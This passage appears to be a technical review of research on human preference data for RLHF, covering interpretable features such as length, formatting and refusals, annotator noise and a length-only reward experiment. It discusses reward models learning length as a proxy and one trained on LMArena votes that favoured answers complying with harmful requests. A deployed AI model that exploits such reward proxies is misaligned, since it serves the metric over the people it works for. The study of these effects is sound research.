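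To interpret a feature, they give GPT-5 five answer pairs for which the feature's value is large and ask for a short description of how the answers differ. A smaller model then reads 300 other pairs and records which answer fits the description better. They discard the feature if these judgments don't correlate with its values. Across seven datasets, 160 of the 224 features passed this test.

Up to this point the method needs no labels. They enter in a logistic regression, which Movva and colleagues run for each feature $j$:

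$$P(A\text{ chosen})=\sigma(\alpha+\beta_j z_j+\gamma\,\ell_\Delta)$$

Here $z_j$ is the value of the feature, $\ell_\Delta$ is the difference in word count, and the regression estimates $\alpha$, $\beta_j$ and $\gamma$ from the labels. Because the equation includes length, $\beta_j$ shows whether the feature predicts choices between answers of equal length. Under a strict significance test, 98 of the 160 features did.

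### How much the features predict

Some of the effects are large. On LMArena, a website where visitors vote between answers from two anonymous models, an answer with Markdown formatting (headings, lists, bold text) had a predicted win rate 19 percentage points higher than an equally long answer without it. For an answer that refused the request, the predicted win rate was 31 points lower. In Community Alignment, a dataset in which one model wrote all the candidate answers, using prose instead of a list was associated with a drop of 48 points.

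Movva and colleagues then used all the features together and compared them with a reward model fine-tuned from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. They measured both by AUC, the area under the ROC curve. Given a randomly chosen pair that answer A won and another that answer B won, AUC is the probability that a predictor gives A better odds in the pair A won. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

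| Dataset | AUC of reward model | AUC of readable features | Share of the gain over chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 0.716 | 0.700 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.722 | 0.671 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.769 | 0.687 | 70% |
| Reddit (SHP) | 0.833 | 0.717 | 65% |
| HH | 0.789 | 0.587 | 30% |
| Average | 0.766 | 0.672 | 67% |

The 67% figure is the average of five very different shares. On LMArena the readable features do almost as well as the reward model, but on HH they achieve less than a third of its gain. Information grows roughly with the square of the margin over chance, so 67% of the gain in AUC is probably less than half of the information.

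A few features provide most of the predictive power. An earlier abstract on the same approach, *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, attributes much of the signal in the embeddings to five to ten concepts per dataset. In the 2026 version of the full paper, using 128 features instead of 32 did not raise the AUC.

It is unclear how much of the 67% comes from length, because neither the paper nor its appendix gives an AUC for length alone. The paper controls for length when it estimates the effects of single features, but its combined prediction uses only the features, and some of these, such as "gives terse responses", are nearly measures of length. The closest figures are those given earlier, where length accounted for half of the reward model's gain in accuracy in Singhal and colleagues' WebGPT test and at most about a third of the usable information in HH's helpfulness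 labels.

Movva and colleagues made two choices that probably make the readable share look larger than it would be in general. They removed prompts with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding questions, because correctness may dominate the choice on those prompts and embeddings are unlikely to capture it. They also used one small reward model for comparison. An 8-billion-parameter version was no better on Community Alignment (68.7% accuracy against 68.6%), but a much stronger model might predict choices more accurately from the text.

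Adding the prompt made almost no difference. When Movva and colleagues embedded each answer together with its prompt, the average AUC of a regression on the full embeddings stayed at 0.70. One explanation is that answers often reveal what was asked, since a reply that begins "For a trip to Rome under $1000" makes the request clear. Another is that their regression had no good way to use the prompt. In the 2026 version, they added terms that let the effect of an answer's features depend on the prompt. The average AUC rose only from 0.717 to 0.726, but on HH it rose from 0.647 to 0.674.

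### Length and model identity in PRISM

The name of the model that wrote an answer sometimes predicts people's ratings better than anything in the text. This can be measured in the PRISM dataset, where up to four of 21 models answered each participant's opening message and the participant rated every answer from 1 to 100. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 29,347 of these ratings from 1,396 people. It used simple programs to compute twelve features, including word count, the number of list and heading lines, and the number of phrases typical of refusals.

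Length was the strongest feature. An answer one standard deviation longer received 5.56 more points when the other features, the model and the position on the screen were held fixed. Similarity to the prompt was associated with 3.69 more points, lists and headings with 1.93 more, and refusal language with 2.14 fewer. These differences are modest compared with the 52-point range of ratings within a typical conversation.

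All twelve features together added little to what the model's name and the position explained. Those two accounted for 19.5% of the variation in ratings within a conversation ($R^2=0.195$), and adding the features raised this to 25.6%. The 6.1-point increase is a lower bound on the role of the features, because the regression can attribute some of their effect to the model's name. This can happen if one model always writes at length and people like that. Chen and colleagues don't report how much the features explain on their own.

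In later turns, participants compared two answers from the same model, so the model's name could not help predict their choices. Weights from the first turn picked the preferred answer in 54.8% of these 17,908 pairs, and the effect of length fell to 1.84 points. The 54.8% figure may be the more relevant one for developers, because standard RLHF also takes both answers from one model. But it may understate how well the features can predict choices. Chen and colleagues reused weights from a different stage of the conversation, and two samples from one model are often about equally good, which leaves more of the choice to chance.

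For opening messages, a model using the text features, the writer's identity and the position ordered 65.8% of held-out pairs correctly. That is close to how often people in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated their own choices (68%), though a perfect predictor could score higher than that.

Knowing who the rater was improved predictions only slightly. People differed in how much they rewarded length, with a spread about three quarters as large as the average effect. Yet the most useful personal information raised accuracy by only 0.13 percentage points, while a more flexible model without personal information raised it by 1.11. Chen and colleagues had a median of six conversations per person, too few to estimate individual tastes well. Movva and colleagues had more data per person in Community Alignment, where they estimate that 18% of annotators, unlike the majority, prefer paragraphs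 to lists. Learning this one preference from 16 of a person's conversations raised the AUC by up to 1.1%.

### Preferences that cancel out in HH

The features predicted choices worst on HH, where *Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) also found little signal in individual features. Chosen answers were on average 2.87 words longer than rejected ones. The correlation with being chosen was 0.017 for positive sentiment and −0.007 for polite phrases. The refusal detector flagged about 72–73% of both chosen and rejected answers, a rate so high that it probably included many answers that weren't refusals.

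Averages like these can hide strong opposing preferences. In the same dataset, Movva and colleagues found that win rates were 14 points lower for answers that expressed uncertainty or deflected the question, and also for answers that went along with violent or illegal requests. So people want a refusal for some prompts and not for others. Refusals can then be equally common in chosen and rejected answers even though raters care a great deal about them. This may be why letting a feature's effect vary with the prompt helped more on HH than on average.

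The same problem affects length. Oprea and Bâra pooled the helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, so a preference for detail in one set could disappear in the average if it is absent or reversed in the other. An average difference of three words also doesn't show how often the longer answer won.

Oprea and Bâra's other result is harder to explain. They gave ten models four extra features: length, a toxicity score, a refusal indicator and the similarity between the answer and the prompt. The best model's AUC rose from 0.74 to 0.84, and its pairwise accuracy rose from 72% to 83%. Length alone added 0.03 to the AUC. They attribute the improvement to interactions between features that are weak individually. That is possible, but the models already had the prompt and the answer, and all four features can be computed from those.

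The models may have been bad at extracting these features from the text, in which case supplying them directly would help without adding anything new about the raters. Movva and colleagues' reward model reached 0.789 on a filtered version of HH from the text alone, so the text-only baseline of 0.74 was probably weak. That would still leave a gap of about 0.05, which four features with such small differences are unlikely to explain.

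### How much the opening of an answer gives away

A reward model may predict preferences almost as well from part of each answer as from the whole. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on only the opening of each answer in several datasets. On UltraFeedback, accuracy on held-out pairs was 88% with whole answers, 87% with the first 40% of each answer and 70.5% with the first 10%.

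UltraFeedback's labels come from GPT-4, but Qi and colleagues repeated the experiment with SHP, which uses comments and votes from Reddit users. Reward models trained on whole comments scored 70.1% on RewardBench, a separate collection of pairs, compared with 69.9% when trained on the first 40% of each comment and 67.1% when trained on the first quarter. These scores measure how well the training transfers to other pairs, not how well the models predict the Reddit votes.

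Overall scores can hide large changes in individual categories. With another dataset, Skywork, cutting the answers to 40% of their length raised the RewardBench total slightly, from 75.9% to 76.4%. But the score on ordinary chat fell from 81% to 70%, while the score on reasoning rose from 70% to 81%. Something in the removed text evidently mattered for chat.

An answer's opening is a fair sample of the whole, because a good writer is usually good from the first sentence. Being able to predict choices from openings therefore doesn't show that raters read only the opening, or that the signal is superficial. The opening also tends to reveal simple features such as refusals and bulleted layouts, which generally appear at the start. The shortened answers even keep their relative lengths, because Qi and colleagues kept a fixed percentage of each one. Cutting answers of 300 and 100 words to 40%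 leaves 120 and 40.

### How the pairs limit what the labels can show

A label can reveal a preference only if the two answers differ in the relevant way. If both answers to every question about marriage take a traditional view, the labels can't show whether people prefer a secular one. Movva and colleagues call the differences between the answers in a dataset its measurable preferences, and the differences that predict the labels its expressed preferences. Developers can check the measurable preferences before paying for any labels.

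How well visible features predict people's choices depends on where the answers come from, as PRISM and Community Alignment show. Both projects told participants to start conversations about values. PRISM's answers came from 21 different models and differ mainly in style, tone and whether the model engages with the subject at all. Community Alignment's answers came from one model asked for four responses with diverse values, and they differ more in content, such as whether they stress sustainability or social justice. Researchers will therefore find that people care about refusals in PRISM and about topics in Community Alignment, even if the two groups of participants have identical tastes.

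How often a feature differs also determines how well it predicts. Suppose the answers differ in some feature in a share $p$ of pairs, and the preferred side of that difference wins with probability $w$. A rule that follows the feature and guesses on the other pairs is right with probability

$$\tfrac12+p\,(w-\tfrac12)$$

On LMArena, the two answers differ in Markdown formatting in 45% of pairs. If a 19-point effect means that the formatted answer wins 59.5% of those pairs, a rule that picks the formatted answer, and guesses at random in the other pairs, is right 54.3% of the time. The preference against refusals is stronger, at 31 points, but only 16% of pairs contain one refusal and one real attempt, so a rule that avoids refusals is right 52.5% of the time. If half the pairs were like this, the same preference would predict about 58% of choices.

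The way researchers select pairs can also make the same dataset look easier or harder to predict. Movva and colleagues kept only the best-rated and worst-rated answers to each PRISM prompt, while Chen and colleagues kept every pair with different ratings, including many close calls. For Reddit, Movva and colleagues required the winning comment to have at least twice as many upvotes as the other. Dropping close calls removes noise, so it raises the accuracy of almost any predictor.

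The raters differ as well. Flippant jokes help an answer on Reddit and LMArena but hurt it on HH. LMArena's visitors like an informal tone, while PRISM's paid participants dislike it. The studies also control for different things. Movva and colleagues compare answers of equal length, Chen and colleagues also control for the model and the position, and Oprea and Bâra control for nothing in their simple comparisons. A 19-point effect on win rate in one study and a 1.93-point effect on ratings in another may reflect the same taste for formatting.

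### Readable features that aren't cheap

"Readable" only means that a person can understand the description of a feature, so the 67% is not the share of human feedback that a few simple rules could replace. In Community Alignment, the feature "directly answers prompts with concrete, practical suggestions" went with a 36-point higher win rate. That is close to a definition of a helpful answer, and detecting it takes a capable language model rather than a program that counts headings. In the dataset behind Tülu 3, one of the strongest features was coherent, fluent language, at +43 points. When features like these predict the labels, raters may simply be choosing the better answer.

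The autoencoder finds the features without labels, but the regression needs labels to estimate which features people like and how much. Since many preferences change sign between datasets, a developer can't safely reuse weights fitted to other raters' choices. People fairly consistently liked direct, relevant answers and preferred structured formatting to paragraphs, but only the formatting preference is easy to turn into a rule that needs neither labels nor a language model. Still, estimating 32 weights should take far fewer labels than training a full reward model.

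### What the raters responded to

All these studies are correlational, and answers differ in many ways at once. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) points out that this generally makes it unclear which difference drove a choice.

In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 produce legal documents at three levels of quality and asked practising lawyers to compare them. The lawyers picked the document meant to be better 66.9% of the time. But that document was also longer in 99.3% of pairs, so always choosing the longer one would have matched the lawyers' choices about as often. We can't tell from these labels whether the lawyers recognised better work or preferred longer documents. Separating the two requires pairs in which the better document is shorter, which Yang and colleagues constructed for a follow-up with 12 annotators.

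Annotators' own explanations suggest that the features often correspond to something they noticed. Some annotators in Community Alignment wrote down why they chose an answer, and an AI judge found that 60.4% of these explanations mentioned at least one of the pair's four most active features, compared with 33.3% for four inactive features picked at random. But the high rate for random features suggests that some of the matches are loose, and people don't always know why they chose something.

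In PRISM, people's reasons had more to do with their opinion of an answer than with features a program could count. Participants rated longer answers as more factual and covering more viewpoints. Length could therefore influence ratings indirectly, by making an answer seem well informed, and sometimes that impression will be correct. Chen and colleagues can't tell how often it is correct, because they measured factual content only crudely, by counting numbers and capitalised words.

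There is better evidence that some people care about length itself. Participants who asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ones, while those who asked for longer answers gave it more. About 24% of participants asked for more length or detail at least once and 7% asked for less, though the search rules missed many indirect requests. When someone who asked for longer answers prefers the longer one, the label may record what they wanted.

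Eye tracking shows what raters look at, which isn't the same as what they like. In one pair of answers about flavourings for beef patties, from *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), the annotator's gaze lingered on a strange remark about using mayonnaise as a weapon. The annotator chose the answer containing it, but probably not because of the remark.

A feature can strongly predict choices without being the reason for them. In Community Alignment, answers that stressed sustainability had a win rate 34 points lower. The annotators weren't obviously hostile to the environment, since 75% of them described themselves as centrist or left-leaning. The advice was mostly irrelevant to the request. For example, when someone asked for stylish outfits for a formal event, one answer told them to rent or buy second-hand. A person reading those pairs can see this, but a reward model trained on them may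 learn to mark down any mention of sustainability, even in answers to people who asked about it.

Movva and colleagues tested what a reward model learned from one such feature, refusal, in LMArena votes. Visitors often preferred an answer that complied with a harmful request to one that refused. A reward model trained on their votes picked the safe answer on only 8.9% of the safety questions in RewardBench 2, where guessing would get 25%. When Movva and colleagues reversed the 1,000 labels with the strongest values of the refusal feature and trained again, the model picked the safe answer on 46.2% of those questions, with no measurable loss on the rest of the benchmark.

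## What human choices contain that written criteria miss

A reward model trained on whole answers predicted people's choices better than a few dozen readable features did in every dataset where Movva and colleagues compared them. The reward model must have used information in the text that the features leave out. A longer list of features or better instructions for an AI judge might capture it, but anything that no list captures has to be learned from the choices themselves.

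Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, tried to measure that last part. Their dataset, CreativePreferences, has 317 million judgments of 2.8 million texts, arranged into 42 prediction tasks in seven fields: code, mathematics, law and policy, peer review, journalism, fiction and humour. The judgments are decisions people had already made for their own reasons, not for RLHF, such as merging a code change, accepting a paper or upvoting a story. They also depend on things other than the text. Citation counts, for example, partly measure attention.

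### Programs, written criteria and a trained model

Spangher and colleagues built three predictors for each task. The first uses only programs, which can count words or check whether code passes its tests. The second adds criteria written in plain language, such as whether a story reads aloud without stumbles, and an AI judge scores each text on them. The third, the full model, is an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the texts and their outcomes. If $A$ is a predictor's AUC, the share of the predictable preference that people can put into words is

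$$\frac{A_{\text{criteria}}-0.5}{A_{\text{full}}-0.5}$$

Programs and written criteria together predict upvotes on stories in Reddit's WritingPrompts forum with an AUC of 0.665, while the full model reaches 0.792. Subtracting the 0.5 expected by chance from each gives an articulable share of $0.165/0.292$, or 57%.

Across the 28 tasks with a usable full model, the share is at least 85% in code, mathematics, journalism and law. The paper's introduction gives a range of 61–85% for humour, fiction and peer review together, with peer review and fiction at about 61% and humour at about 85%. Humour is also unusual because programs alone capture only about 30% of the predictable preference, so the reasons people like a joke are apparently easier to describe than to compute. Individual tasks can differ from their field's figure, and the written criteria miss up to 26% on some mathematics tasks.

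These percentages are shares of the AUC margin. Information grows roughly with the square of that margin, so 61% of the margin probably corresponds to less than 40% of the information.

The search for criteria and the model that weighted them both used labelled examples, so an articulable share of 85% doesn't mean that a developer could do without 85% of the labels. Spangher and colleagues came closer to a label-free test when they asked the AI judge to predict the outcome directly, with no criteria and no training. It scored 0.835 on citations and 0.724 on jokes, not far below the full model's 0.884 and 0.747. On stories it scored only 0.607, against 0.792. The judge's pretraining data may have included the papers and jokes, along with signs of how popular they were.

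What the written criteria miss matters most when someone has to pick a winner. When the full model and the criteria picked different papers in the citation task, the full model picked the actual winner 4.4 times as often as the criteria did. For stories, the ratio was 1.5. The full model picked winners more often than the criteria in 13 of 16 tasks.

### Criteria not yet found

Perhaps the search just missed some good criteria. To estimate how many, Spangher and colleagues borrowed capture-recapture, which ecologists use to estimate how many species they haven't seen. If most of the latest catch belongs to known species, few are left to find. Applied to criteria, the estimated limit on what further searching could add is

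$$G\cdot\frac{\mu}{1-\mu}$$

where $G$ is the AUC gained from searching so far and $\mu$ is the share of the last round's proposals that were new. For stories, $G=0.015$ and $\mu=0.367$, so more searching should add at most 0.009. That would barely dent the gap of 0.127.

The formula assumes that the search finds the most valuable criteria first, which is doubtful. When Spangher and colleagues added criteria from three other published search methods, the AUC for stories rose from 0.665 to 0.703, a gain four times the predicted limit. Gains exceeded the limit on ten of thirteen tasks. The researchers also stopped each search early to test whether the formula would have predicted the later gains. It did so at 18 of 30 stopping points according to the appendix, but at all 30 according to the main text.

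They therefore made a second estimate that included the outside criteria, then applied the formula. Across those thirteen tasks, the average share that criteria miss fell from 38% to 21%, and the articulable share for stories rose from 57% to 73%. So nearly half of the apparent gap came from an incomplete search. The full model still led by at least 0.01 on eleven of the thirteen tasks.

Adding criteria written specifically to close the gap did not change the AUC for stories. A strong language model was given stories that the full model had judged correctly and the existing criteria had not, and it proposed new criteria from them. Two people who read such texts from several fields mentioned clear writing, a twist or a new idea. It is hard to write a rule that recognises these qualities, even though they are easy to name.

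### Describing a story instead of listing rules

A list of criteria is only one way to put a preference into words. In another test, the AI judge described each story in 60 words without seeing the votes or the criteria. Spangher and colleagues then trained the same kind of model on these descriptions instead of the stories. With 6,000 examples, the model reached an AUC of 0.752, closing about 68% of the gap between the written criteria and the full model.

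They had decided beforehand that if the full text's advantage over the criteria came from tacit knowledge, which people use but can't state, the descriptions should lose at least half of that advantage. The descriptions lost about a third. The result held up with all 76,867 training stories, where the descriptions reached 0.771 and the full text 0.802, so the descriptions kept 77% of the advantage.

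This seriously weakens the claim that human choices reflect tacit knowledge, at least for stories. A 60-word description of a particular story can capture most of what the criteria missed. Plot summaries with no evaluative language did almost as well, so the descriptions weren't relying on the describer's own verdicts. But the model still needed the votes to learn which kinds of story people like, so a preference can be hard to learn without asking people even if it is easy to express once someone has read the story.

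### Timing, fashion and shared taste

Some of what the written criteria miss reflects when a story was posted and its position in the thread, rather than readers' preferences about the text. Those two facts predict story upvotes with an AUC of 0.829, better than the full model does from the text. Among stories posted at similar points in a thread, the full model's lead over the criteria is about 30% smaller, probably because it had learned features of stories that tend to be posted early.

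Some of what human choices contain beyond the written criteria is short-lived. On jokes from 2019 and 2020, a full model trained on all years led the criteria by 0.060, but one trained only on jokes up to 2018 led by just 0.007. The smaller training set may explain part of the drop. In peer review, the lead fell only slightly, from 0.156 to 0.144.

However, the remainder doesn't seem to come from a few people's quirks. On a mathematics forum where users offer bounties for good answers, the lead was 0.029 for people whose earlier decisions were in the training data and 0.032 for people with no decisions in it.

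### Scores, reasons and choices in chat data

Chat labels also contain details that ratings miss. For *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), three to five annotators rated two answers separately and then chose between them. When both answers had the same helpfulness score, the annotators still leaned towards one of them 45.5% of the time. Some of that is chance, because the form didn't allow ties. Three people choosing at random between the two "slightly better" options would all pick the same side a quarter of the time, so the excess over chance is at most about 20 percentage points.

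The annotators also explained their choices. A reward model trained to write out those reasons before its verdict scored 88.1% on RewardBench, against 90.0% for one trained to give only the verdict. The gap was mostly in mathematics and code, and on the hardest chat comparisons the model with reasons did better, 82.2% to 80.0%. The lower overall score therefore doesn't show that the reasons left something out. Learning to write long explanations may have interfered with learning to give the right verdict.

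### Differences between people

A model that doesn't know who is choosing can only learn preferences that many people share. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, imagine a question on which 51% of users prefer one answer and 49% prefer the other. A policy that always gives the more popular answer disappoints nearly half its users every time. They instead give user $h$ a personal reward:

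$$r_h(x,y)=\phi(x,y)\cdot w_h$$

Here $\phi(x,y)$ is a list of features of the answer, which the model learns from many raters' choices, and $w_h$ is how much user $h$ values each one. For a new user, the features stay fixed and the model learns only the weights, which took about 30 comparisons. The training data must record who made each choice, because features learned without that information personalised no better than an ordinary reward model.

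The figure of 30 is probably optimistic because the users were simulated. Each user liked or disliked each of 13 simple features, such as length or the number of adverbs, and never made a mistake. Barreto and colleagues also tried existing reward models in place of users, and their method matched or beat a shared model in most cases. But they had first removed the pairs on which nearly all of these reward models agreed.

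Real people's tastes can often be put into words too. Sorensen and colleagues had a language model turn a person's past ratings into a short "value profile", and on their four large datasets the profiles kept over 70% of the usable information in those ratings. For chat, the profiles separated people who like simple answers from people who like nuanced, comprehensive ones, which seems partly a preference about length. But the chat data, from PRISM, were noisy, and personal information barely improved Chen and colleagues' predictions of PRISM ratings.

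In a 2025 talk, *The Limits of Preferences*, Pyatkin argued that annotators often disagree because they hold different views, not because someone made an error. Standard data cleaning removes both kinds of disagreement. In the HelpSteer2 data, agreement between annotators was 0.489, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.878 after Wang and colleagues kept the three most similar judgments for each pair, then dropped pairs with widely spread judgments or no clear winner. This filtering makes the training data cleaner, but we can't tell from the higher agreement whether the discarded judgments were mistakes.

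### People who contradict themselves

Many disagreements may not reflect anyone's values. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 683 pairs of ratings in PRISM in which one person had rated the same or nearly the same exchange twice. In 136 of those pairs, the two ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" three times, at 10, 50 and 100.

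They examined 44 of the inconsistent cases in which the prompt, answer and model were all identical. They judged that the person had no real preference in 57% of them and formed one on the spot in 32%. One person rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and later 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. Since all 44 cases were chosen for being inconsistent, the percentages don't describe PRISM as a whole. Ratings may also exaggerate the problem for RLHF, because a person who becomes stricter over time can give both answers lower scores and still prefer the same one.

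Their best-known result comes from another dataset, PluriHarms, in which people rated how harmful prompts were. Filtering out inconsistent annotators changed 18.6% of the majority verdicts on harm. Inconsistent annotators gave lower harm ratings, so their errors didn't cancel out. The less consistent half of the annotators gave ratings 13 points lower on average than the more consistent half, so dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall average by about 6.5 points.

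Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that inconsistency biases the verdicts. Another possibility is that filtering favours strict raters over careful ones, because people who rate nearly everything close to 100 have little room to vary and will look consistent whether or not they read carefully. Ghafouri and colleagues also haven't tested whether a reward model trained on the filtered labels is any better.

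### Separating noise from taste

To find out how much disagreement is noise and how much is taste, one needs two kinds of repetition on the same pairs. The same person must judge a pair twice, and a different person must judge it too. Suppose a given person picks answer A in a given pair with probability $p$, independently each time. They repeat their choice with probability $p^2+(1-p)^2$. Let $a_{\text{self}}$ be the average rate at which people repeat their own choices and $a_{\text{other}}$ the rate at which two people agree. Then

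$$a_{\text{self}}-a_{\text{other}}=2\,\mathrm{Var}(p)$$

where the variance is across people, averaged over pairs. If everyone has the same $p$ for each pair, people agree with each other as often as they agree with themselves, and all the disagreement is noise. If the two answers appear in random order, the variance of a label splits into three shares that sum to 1:

| Source | Share of variance | If $a_{\text{self}}=80\%$ and $a_{\text{other}}=70\%$ |
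|---|---|---|
| Shared preference | $2a_{\text{other}}-1$ | 40% |
| Personal taste | $2(a_{\text{self}}-a_{\text{other}})$ | 20% |
| Noise | $2(1-a_{\text{self}})$ | 40% |

An ordinary reward model can learn only the preferences that people share. The rest of what their choices contain is noise, which is useless, and personal taste, which is useful to a developer who builds a model for each user.

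Published agreement rates can't simply be combined to estimate the share of choices due to personal taste. InstructGPT's labelers agreed with each other 73% of the time, while participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated their own choices 68% of the time. The studies used different pairs, and combining their rates would give personal taste a negative share.

Averages over many people don't settle the question either, because averaging removes personal taste along with the noise. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of advertising in chatbot answers, split its labels into random halves and found almost the same average preferences in both, with reliabilities of 0.966 and 0.975, but individuals could still differ a great deal.

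*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) measured both how consistently annotators repeated their own ratings and how well they agreed with each other, although they rated how similar two answers were instead of choosing the better one. Every repeated rating was within one point of the original on a five-point scale. Agreement between annotators on overall similarity was only 0.373, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This suggests that annotators have stable personal standards, but the two measures aren't directly comparable, and being within one point is a lenient test.

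The annotators saw the answers in each repeated pair in reverse order. This is a sensible precaution, because someone who always picks the second answer would otherwise repeat every choice, and the formula would count that habit as a real preference. Remembering the first choice also makes people look more consistent than they are.

Repeat labels use up labels that a developer could use for something else. Barreto and colleagues derive a limit on a reward model's error for new users. For a fixed number of labels, this limit is lowest when every label comes from a different person. But with one label per person, a developer can't tell a mistake from an unusual taste. Ghafouri and colleagues report that most widely used RLHF datasets have few or no repeats, and suggest adding a small subset of them. In the example above, 1,000 pairs judged twice by one person and once by another would be enough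 to estimate the share of personal taste with a standard error of about 3 percentage points.

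## Training with length as the only reward

The length-only reward that Singhal and colleagues used in 2023 counted tokens and ignored everything else. It favoured a target length instead of growing without limit:

$$R^*(y)=1-\left|\frac{\mathrm{len}(y)}{L}-1\right|$$

Here $\mathrm{len}(y)$ is the number of tokens in answer $y$ and $L$ is the target length. An answer of $L$ tokens scores 1, and an answer of $0.5L$ or $1.5L$ tokens scores 0.5.

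The researchers trained Llama-7B, an open model Meta released in early 2023, with proximal policy optimization (PPO), then the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF. For comparison, they trained other policies with learned reward models, as is usual. As a baseline with no further training, they sampled eight answers from the SFT model and kept the longest.

The experiment used three datasets, WebGPT, Stack and RLCD. Stack pairs answers from the technical site Stack Exchange and labels them by upvotes. In RLCD, a language model wrote both answers in each pair, one of them under an instruction such as "generate unhelpful outputs", and the instruction determined the label. Only WebGPT's labels come from people who were asked to compare two answers. The target lengths were 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD, compared with SFT averages of 100, 203 and 59. Singhal and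 colleagues picked these targets by hand to make answers longer, but not too long.

| Win rate against the SFT model (average tokens) | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| Length-only reward | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| Length-only reward, no KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight SFT answers | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |
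| Recovered fraction, length-only reward | 75% | about 112% | about 108% |

With 500 test prompts per dataset, each recovered fraction has a standard error of roughly 25 to 40 percentage points, so none is distinguishable from 100%. On average, the length-only rewards worked about as well as the learned ones. Each type gained 29 points in total across the three datasets, which gives a pooled fraction of 100% with a standard error of about 19 points.

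On WebGPT, the length-only policy wrote just 18 tokens more than the SFT model, while the policy with the learned reward wrote 130 more and won only slightly more often. Rescaling the learned reward or leaving very long samples out of the updates held answers to about 128 tokens. Those policies still won 49% and 48% of comparisons with the policy trained the standard way, so its extra hundred or so tokens seem to have added very little.

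### How much of the reward came from length

Singhal and colleagues also checked what the ordinary policies had done to raise their reward. They sorted answers into buckets 20 tokens wide and compared the trained policy with the SFT model inside each bucket. The non-length reward gain is the average improvement at equal length:

$$\mathrm{NRG}=\sum_b\frac{n_b}{N}\Big(\bar R_b^{\,\mathrm{PPO}}-\bar R_b^{\,\mathrm{SFT}}\Big)$$

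where $\bar R_b$ is a model's average reward in bucket $b$, $n_b$ is the number of answers from both models in that bucket, and $N$ is the total number of answers. On WebGPT the reward rose by 0.82 overall but by only 0.02 at equal length, so about 2% of the gain had nothing to do with length. The share was 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. Stack's figure is probably high in part because the SFT model's answers were already close to the 256-token limit and had little room to grow.

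The 2% figure is unreliable because the trained policy's WebGPT answers were so long that few fell in the same length bucket as an SFT answer. With a stronger KL penalty, the lengths overlapped more and the figure rose to 15%.

More importantly, this is a share of the reward, not of quality. Among eight answers to the same WebGPT question, the reward model's scores had an average correlation of 0.72 with length, so it may give an answer little credit for improving in other ways. In one published example, the question was which mixture a strong magnet will separate. The SFT model incorrectly chose paper cups and plastic cups. The trained policy correctly chose iron nails and aluminium nails, in a much longer answer that included a paragraph on why the other options fail.

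### Why it beat picking the longest answer

On WebGPT and RLCD, picking the longest of eight SFT answers did far worse than the length-only policy, even though the picked answers were longer on average. So the evaluators weren't simply choosing the longer answer.

Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty pushes the model to add real detail instead of padding. Repeating or padding is the easiest way to reach a token target, but the SFT model assigns low probability to that kind of text, so it incurs a larger penalty than real detail does. The RLCD results fit this explanation. Without the penalty, the win rate fell from 64% to 51% and answers overshot the 120-token target by 43 tokens. On WebGPT the win rate dropped only three points, which could be noise, and on Stack removing the penalty made almost no difference.

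The exact solution for the best policy, given in the first section, clarifies what the penalty can do. If the reward depends only on length, then for two answers of equal length to the same prompt

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}$$

because the reward terms cancel. An ideal length-only policy is therefore the SFT model with a different mix of lengths. Whatever is good about its longer answers was already in the SFT model.

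Two explanations remain for why training on length alone beats keeping the longest of eight samples. The first is that the two methods produce different lengths. Keeping the longest sample selects an extreme for every prompt, sometimes an answer that rambles or fails to stop, whereas the target length used in training discourages extremes. The second is that real training doesn't reach the ideal solution. A few hundred updates may teach the policy to explain more in general, which would change its answers at every length. Singhal and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, since they describe the change as qualitative, but none of their runs shows which is right.

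### A weak opponent

On WebGPT, the length-only reward was compared with a weak learned reward model. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the training data so that longer and shorter answers won equally often at each size of length difference, the learned model's accuracy fell from an already low 61.5% to 52.6%. Balancing also shrinks the training set, which may explain part of the drop, but the original reward model had clearly learned little besides length. A reward model that measured answer quality better might have produced a larger gain, and the same length-only run would then have recovered a smaller fraction of it.

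The reward models learned very little from most training pairs, and their confidence on those pairs stayed near zero. They became confident mostly on pairs where the longer answer was preferred. When they were confidently wrong, it was usually because the shorter answer was preferred.

Other results in the same paper show that labels can add more than a preference for length. Balancing the Stack data reduced the reward model's accuracy from 70% to 61.9%, but the policy trained with it beat the standard policy 57% of the time. Its answers averaged 148 tokens, shorter than the SFT model's. On WebGPT, adding pairs in which the losing answer belonged to a different question halved the correlation with length. The resulting policy used 139 tokens instead of 230 and did about as well as the standard one. On RLCD, however, the policy trained with balanced data beat the standard one only 44% of the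 time, and no single fix worked on all three datasets.

Length also isn't a general substitute for preference labels. Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model on Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons, and its scores had a correlation of about −0.3 with length, since a short refusal is often the harmless answer. Training a policy on this reward model didn't lengthen the answers, and a reward for longer answers would have pushed the policy in the wrong direction.

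The experiment shows that in 2023, a common way of training a 7-billion-parameter model on preference labels improved it little more than training it with a length target did, according to AI judges standing in for people. It doesn't show that length accounts for 75% or 100% of the information in people's choices.

### How few labels teach a taste for formatting

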